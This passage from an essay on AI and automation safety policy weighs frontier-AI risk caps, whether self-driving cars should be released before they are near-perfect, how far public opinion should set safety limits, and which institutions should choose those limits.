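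The expected benefits therefore justify haste only if waiting would do very little to reduce the risk. A company may believe that its own waiting would do little, because its competitors would carry on. If three companies each create a 2% chance of catastrophe, one that stops reduces the total from about 6% to 4% but gives up all its revenue. If its customers and researchers move to the other two, the total may hardly fall. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, in which the company that slows down bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

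*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between three AI companies. It takes its main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. These figures are illustrative, and few people would call 40% acceptable. But they show why a company worried about the risk might want a cap on everyone while refusing to slow down alone.

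Small risks also add up while companies wait for someone else to act. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of catastrophe each month gives about an 11% chance within a year.

No institution currently has both a numerical risk limit and the power to enforce it on every developer. Levy and Perl write that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided how often high-risk AI may fail. The EU and California have made safety frameworks part of their rules for frontier developers, but companies still largely choose their own thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to fine a company for exceeding its risk tolerance if it never stated one.

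A national limit would also leave a country exposed to models from elsewhere. MIT points out that the world may still be at risk if one country restricts AI with dangerous capabilities but others do not. A nuclear regulator can refuse to license reactors in its own country, and most of the people an accident would kill live nearby, but an engineered pandemic could start in a country that never approved the model that helped create it.

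## Whether limits should follow public opinion

A government that could enforce a limit on every developer would still have to decide how strict to make it. The public often wants a stricter limit than a count of deaths would justify. Some people argue that regulators shouldn't wait for public approval if a system already saves lives. This argument is most developed for self-driving cars.

### The argument for early deployment

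The argument is that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers and get better with use, so delaying them means more people die. On this view, regulators should allow the cars now, even if the public demands a higher standard.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) proposed allowing the cars once they are safer than the average human driver. For RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built a model to estimate how many lives could be lost by waiting for better cars. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and whether human driving gets safer.

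Early release saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most. The difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND published two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
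|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than people | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The dates are assumptions, not forecasts. The cars become 90% safer only five years sooner with early release, so most of the gap probably comes from people starting to buy them 20 years earlier. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said this had no influence on the work.)

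In a magazine essay, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin restates the argument, calling the stricter demand on machines a double standard that lets people die. Some members of the public agree. One, quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), commented that "it makes no sense to hold AVs to much higher standards" than human drivers.

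### Safer than which drivers, and for whom?

Crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches the average is "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*). Goodall used recordings of more than 3,500 drivers to estimate that a model driver (sober, rested, attentive and cautious) crashes 13.5 times per million miles, compared with 20.2 for all driving. A car 10% safer than average would still crash about 35% more often than the model driver.

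Nearly all of the difference came from inattention, and leaving out only drunk driving lowered the average to just 20.1. But these figures include minor bumps, and drunk driving probably matters much more for deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions an even stricter goal of no crashes that are the car's fault.

The average driver is still the right comparison for counting lives saved, provided self-driving cars replace average drivers. If robotaxis mostly replace sober taxi drivers, that comparison overstates how many lives the robotaxis save.

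Comparing a new automated car with the average car can also make the computer driver look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the new car may owe its good record to features such as automatic emergency braking. Suppose those features cut crashes by 30% and the computer driver then raises them by 20%. The car would have 16% fewer crashes than average (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84), but with a person driving it would have 30% fewer.

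An average also doesn't show who is harmed. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone still killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this, with good reason, despite the 30,000 lives saved.

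Real patterns are less extreme and harder to interpret. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district also has unusually many emergency calls, which probably explains part of the concentration.

Waymo's published record counters some of these objections by showing fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as well as to people in cars. But American rules don't require companies to publish the mileage behind their crash counts. Slotkin calls this "a numerator with no denominator", and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, make the same complaint. The first premise is therefore well supported for Waymo's cars on city streets, but not for self-driving cars in general.

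### Do the cars have to be on the road to improve?

Nearly all the benefit of self-driving cars in RAND's model depends on the cars becoming much safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. If they covered 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600.

Koopman compares an immature fleet of self-driving cars to 18-year-old drivers. Society accepts these drivers' higher crash rate partly because they are a small share of all drivers and mature within a few years. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old and never matured, the roads could become more dangerous. A bad software update could also make a whole fleet worse overnight.

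The reply is that a company can send a fix to every car at once, whereas each teenager has to learn separately. A regulator could also require improvement after release, for example by allowing cars that are 10% safer but withdrawing the permit if they aren't 30% safer within three years.

Waymo's record suggests that self-driving cars can improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Its cars achieved 82% fewer injury crashes over a total distance of less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. So a regulator could probably have required cars to be 75% safer, at least by this measure and on city streets, without waiting for mass adoption.

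This weakens the case both for releasing mediocre cars and for holding back good ones. By Waymo's figures, its cars are already 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, more than the four to five times that Chinese and Korean respondents wanted, though the insurers' study implies only about three times. The comparison is rough because both safety estimates are for crashes, while the respondents' ratio was for deaths.

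### When a scandal costs more than a delay

Early release saves lives only if it brings forward the day when most cars are safe. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash against a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt". She thought the cars should probably be released when their safety is between just better than average and nearly perfect.

Suppose releasing the cars five years early carries a 30% chance of a scandal that sets adoption back by 20 years. The average setback is then six years, so early release loses a year overall. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, the average setback is two years and early release gains three years. Nobody knows the real chance, and RAND's totals don't show how much it matters.

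There is some historical evidence for both sides. In 1974, American regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed it within a year. Trent Victor, a safety director at Waymo, told Slotkin that the episode set back car safety technology by years. But Waymo kept growing after Cruise collapsed, so a scandal may hurt one company more than the whole industry.

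The number of lives saved also depends on what the cars replace. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Public reactions can contain information that crash statistics don't include. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars asked remote staff for help faster than the staff could respond, and some stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Slotkin argues that people who were alarmed by this failed to see that the cars were safe, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections and nobody was hurt.

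But Koopman and Widen had warned the year before that a large power cut could disable hundreds of robotaxis at once. If stopped cars delay a fire engine and someone dies in the fire, crash statistics won't include the death. People who saw the blocked intersections and worried about a bigger emergency had noticed a real weakness.

Public judgements are also partly moral. *Perception of risk* argues that lay people's idea of risk reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit. A pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with robotaxis can reasonably object to an extra risk, even if passengers gain more than the pedestrian loses.

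Accountability is another such concern. Criminal courts don't acquit a surgeon of drunk driving for having saved lives, and Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver's good average safety record shouldn't excuse a negligent crash either. This is a strong argument for holding companies liable, but it gives little reason to keep their cars off the road, because a government can allow a fleet based on its overall record and still hold the company responsible for each crash.

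People who demand a lower failure rate may be objecting to how a company or regulator has treated them. Fischhoff suggests that people who protest about tiny risks may feel they are losing "rights and respect", but find that officials will only discuss risks. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe. Oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific kind of risk. If people object to secrecy, halving the failure rate won't satisfy them, but publishing it might, at a much lower cost.

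### What shouldn't count

Some public demands rest on mistakes. Most drivers overrate themselves, and news coverage can make a rare failure seem common.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. Goodall found that participants in the Chinese survey saw American crash rates only about a quarter of the official ones. This may have made their stated limits too strict, though it should have had less effect on the ratio between the limits for human-driven and self-driving cars, because both groups saw the same figures. Goodall also describes a survey by Nees in which most participants wanted self-driving cars to be as safe as the best 1–5% of drivers. Many drivers never crash, so meeting that standard might require the cars never to crash either.

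One way to tell whether a public demand reflects a mistake or a value is to correct people's facts and ask them again. If they drop the demand once they learn how many deaths human drivers cause, it was based on a mistake and shouldn't bind a regulator, but if they keep it, it is more likely to reflect a value. In the American experiment on overconfidence, people largely kept their standard for self-driving cars after such a correction.

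*The Psychology of risk* describes some social scientists' view that risk doesn't exist independently of our minds and cultures. This view is more convincing about which harms to count than about how many occur. People can reasonably disagree about whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's, but not about whether a crash happened.

### Fischhoff's procedure

Fischhoff proposed in 1994 that a technology should benefit every member of society. The proposal is meant to protect individuals without giving each of them a veto, which people could use to demand far more compensation than they thought fair.

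Instead, a panel of ordinary citizens would work out general rules for which trade-offs are acceptable, with as much time and help as they needed. Scientists would then apply the rules to particular technologies in three stages:

- **Screening** identifies the people whose risk is large enough to matter.
- **Balancing** checks whether each of them gets enough benefit in return, perhaps starting with those who face the most risk or gain the least.
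- **Adjusting** makes exceptions that the regulator has announced in advance, such as higher compensation for risks in poor communities.

The rules would follow the values of people with "reasonable" attitudes to risk, and ignore people who would do almost anything to avoid a risk or who hardly care about safety. A technology that didn't meet the rules wouldn't necessarily be banned, but its supporters would have to show why it deserved an exception.

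Fischhoff leaves the hardest choice, which concerns count, to the regulator. If the regulator ruled that dread was irrelevant, the citizens couldn't give it any weight. So the procedure can't settle whether public feelings should affect safety limits, but it requires the regulator to answer that question openly.

### A diagnostic program that fails a minority

Suppose a program reads scans better than doctors overall but does worse for an ethnic minority that had few scans in its training data. The figures are for one year:

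| | Tumours | Missed by doctors | Missed by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 900 | 450 |
| Minority | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

If half of the missed tumours are fatal, the program cuts deaths from 500 to 300 but raises deaths in the minority from 50 to 75.

The argument for early deployment supports the program, and an opinion poll might too, because nine patients in ten are better off. So following public opinion doesn't protect the minority if it only means going with the majority. Fischhoff's test does protect them, because the program increases their own risk.

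The hospital could also have doctors keep reading the minority's scans and let the program read the rest. Deaths would then fall to 275, fewer than with either alone. This policy is fairer and saves more lives, even though the objection that led to it seemed to set fairness against saving lives. However, minority patients might wait longer for their results, and sorting patients by ethnicity can itself be unfair or inaccurate.

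The case is harder if the program misses tumours in people with a genetic variant that nobody has identified. As far as anyone can tell, each patient with a tumour has a 3% chance of dying from a miss instead of 5%, so the program passes Fischhoff's test. It would fail once researchers found the variant. This gives developers a reason not to look for groups their products harm, so a regulator that used the test would have to require them to look.

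### A robotaxi fleet that kills different people

A fleet that halves road deaths can do so in very different ways. Suppose a city compares its human drivers with two possible robotaxi fleets:

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Pedestrians | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Some of the people Fleet A kills would have lived if humans had kept driving. But nobody can identify them in advance, and both groups' risks have halved, so they had no good reason to oppose the fleet beforehand. Their families should still receive compensation if the company was at fault. On city streets, Waymo's record looks more like Fleet A than Fleet B.

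Fleet B makes walking more dangerous. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Koopman similarly wants safety defined as meeting several minimum requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. A good result on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

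Applied strictly, the European rule would keep the human drivers and let 11 more people die in cars each year to spare one pedestrian. That seems too great a loss, especially as many of the people in cars also walk. But ignoring the pedestrians would be wrong, because the company may be able to fix the problem. Slotkin notes that early airbags killed some people, mostly children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags and let manufacturers reduce their force.

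The city could likewise allow Fleet B only if it slows down near crossings. If slowing down saved two pedestrians a year but led to one more death in a car, the fleet would kill two people in cars and seven pedestrians a year. Both groups would then be safer than with human drivers.

### Who should set the level?

Several institutions could choose the limit, and each can justify some decisions but not others.

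| | Can justify | Can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Market and liability | Risks that informed customers choose, and payments to victims | Risks to bystanders who never agreed |
| Expert body | A finding that a system meets a limit | The choice of limit |
| Legislature | Imposing a risk on people who didn't choose it | Sacrificing a minority just because most voters gain |
| Citizens' panel | A claim about what informed people would accept | A binding rule, since nobody elected the panel |

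Liability law usually applies after someone is hurt, and it may protect poor people less. Koopman and Widen cite an argument that residents of disadvantaged areas would probably receive lower compensation, which would make it cheaper to test dangerous cars there.

Expert standards tend to depend on a moral choice that someone else has already made. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", and UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety argument define what "safe" means, as Koopman and Widen explain. Engineers can test whether a car has fewer than one injury crash per million miles, but they aren't trained to judge whether that rate is too high.

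A legislature is best placed to choose the benchmark and decide who may be made worse off, because voters can remove its members. Britain has partly done this by writing the standard of "careful and competent" drivers into law. An expert body can then turn the benchmark into a failure rate and check whether systems meet it, while courts can order companies to compensate people they wrongly harm. Viral videos can sway legislators as much as anyone else, so they should set general rules before a crash rather than during the outcry after it.

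A citizens' panel can tell legislators which demands people still make once they are well informed. Its value depends on who frames the question and whether anyone has to act on the answer. In the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, OpenAI promised to consider and respond to the results but did not commit to following them. Six participants met the company. The organisers also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. If a panel can't reject a technology, its answers can help set the conditions for using it, but they aren't evidence that the public has agreed to use it.
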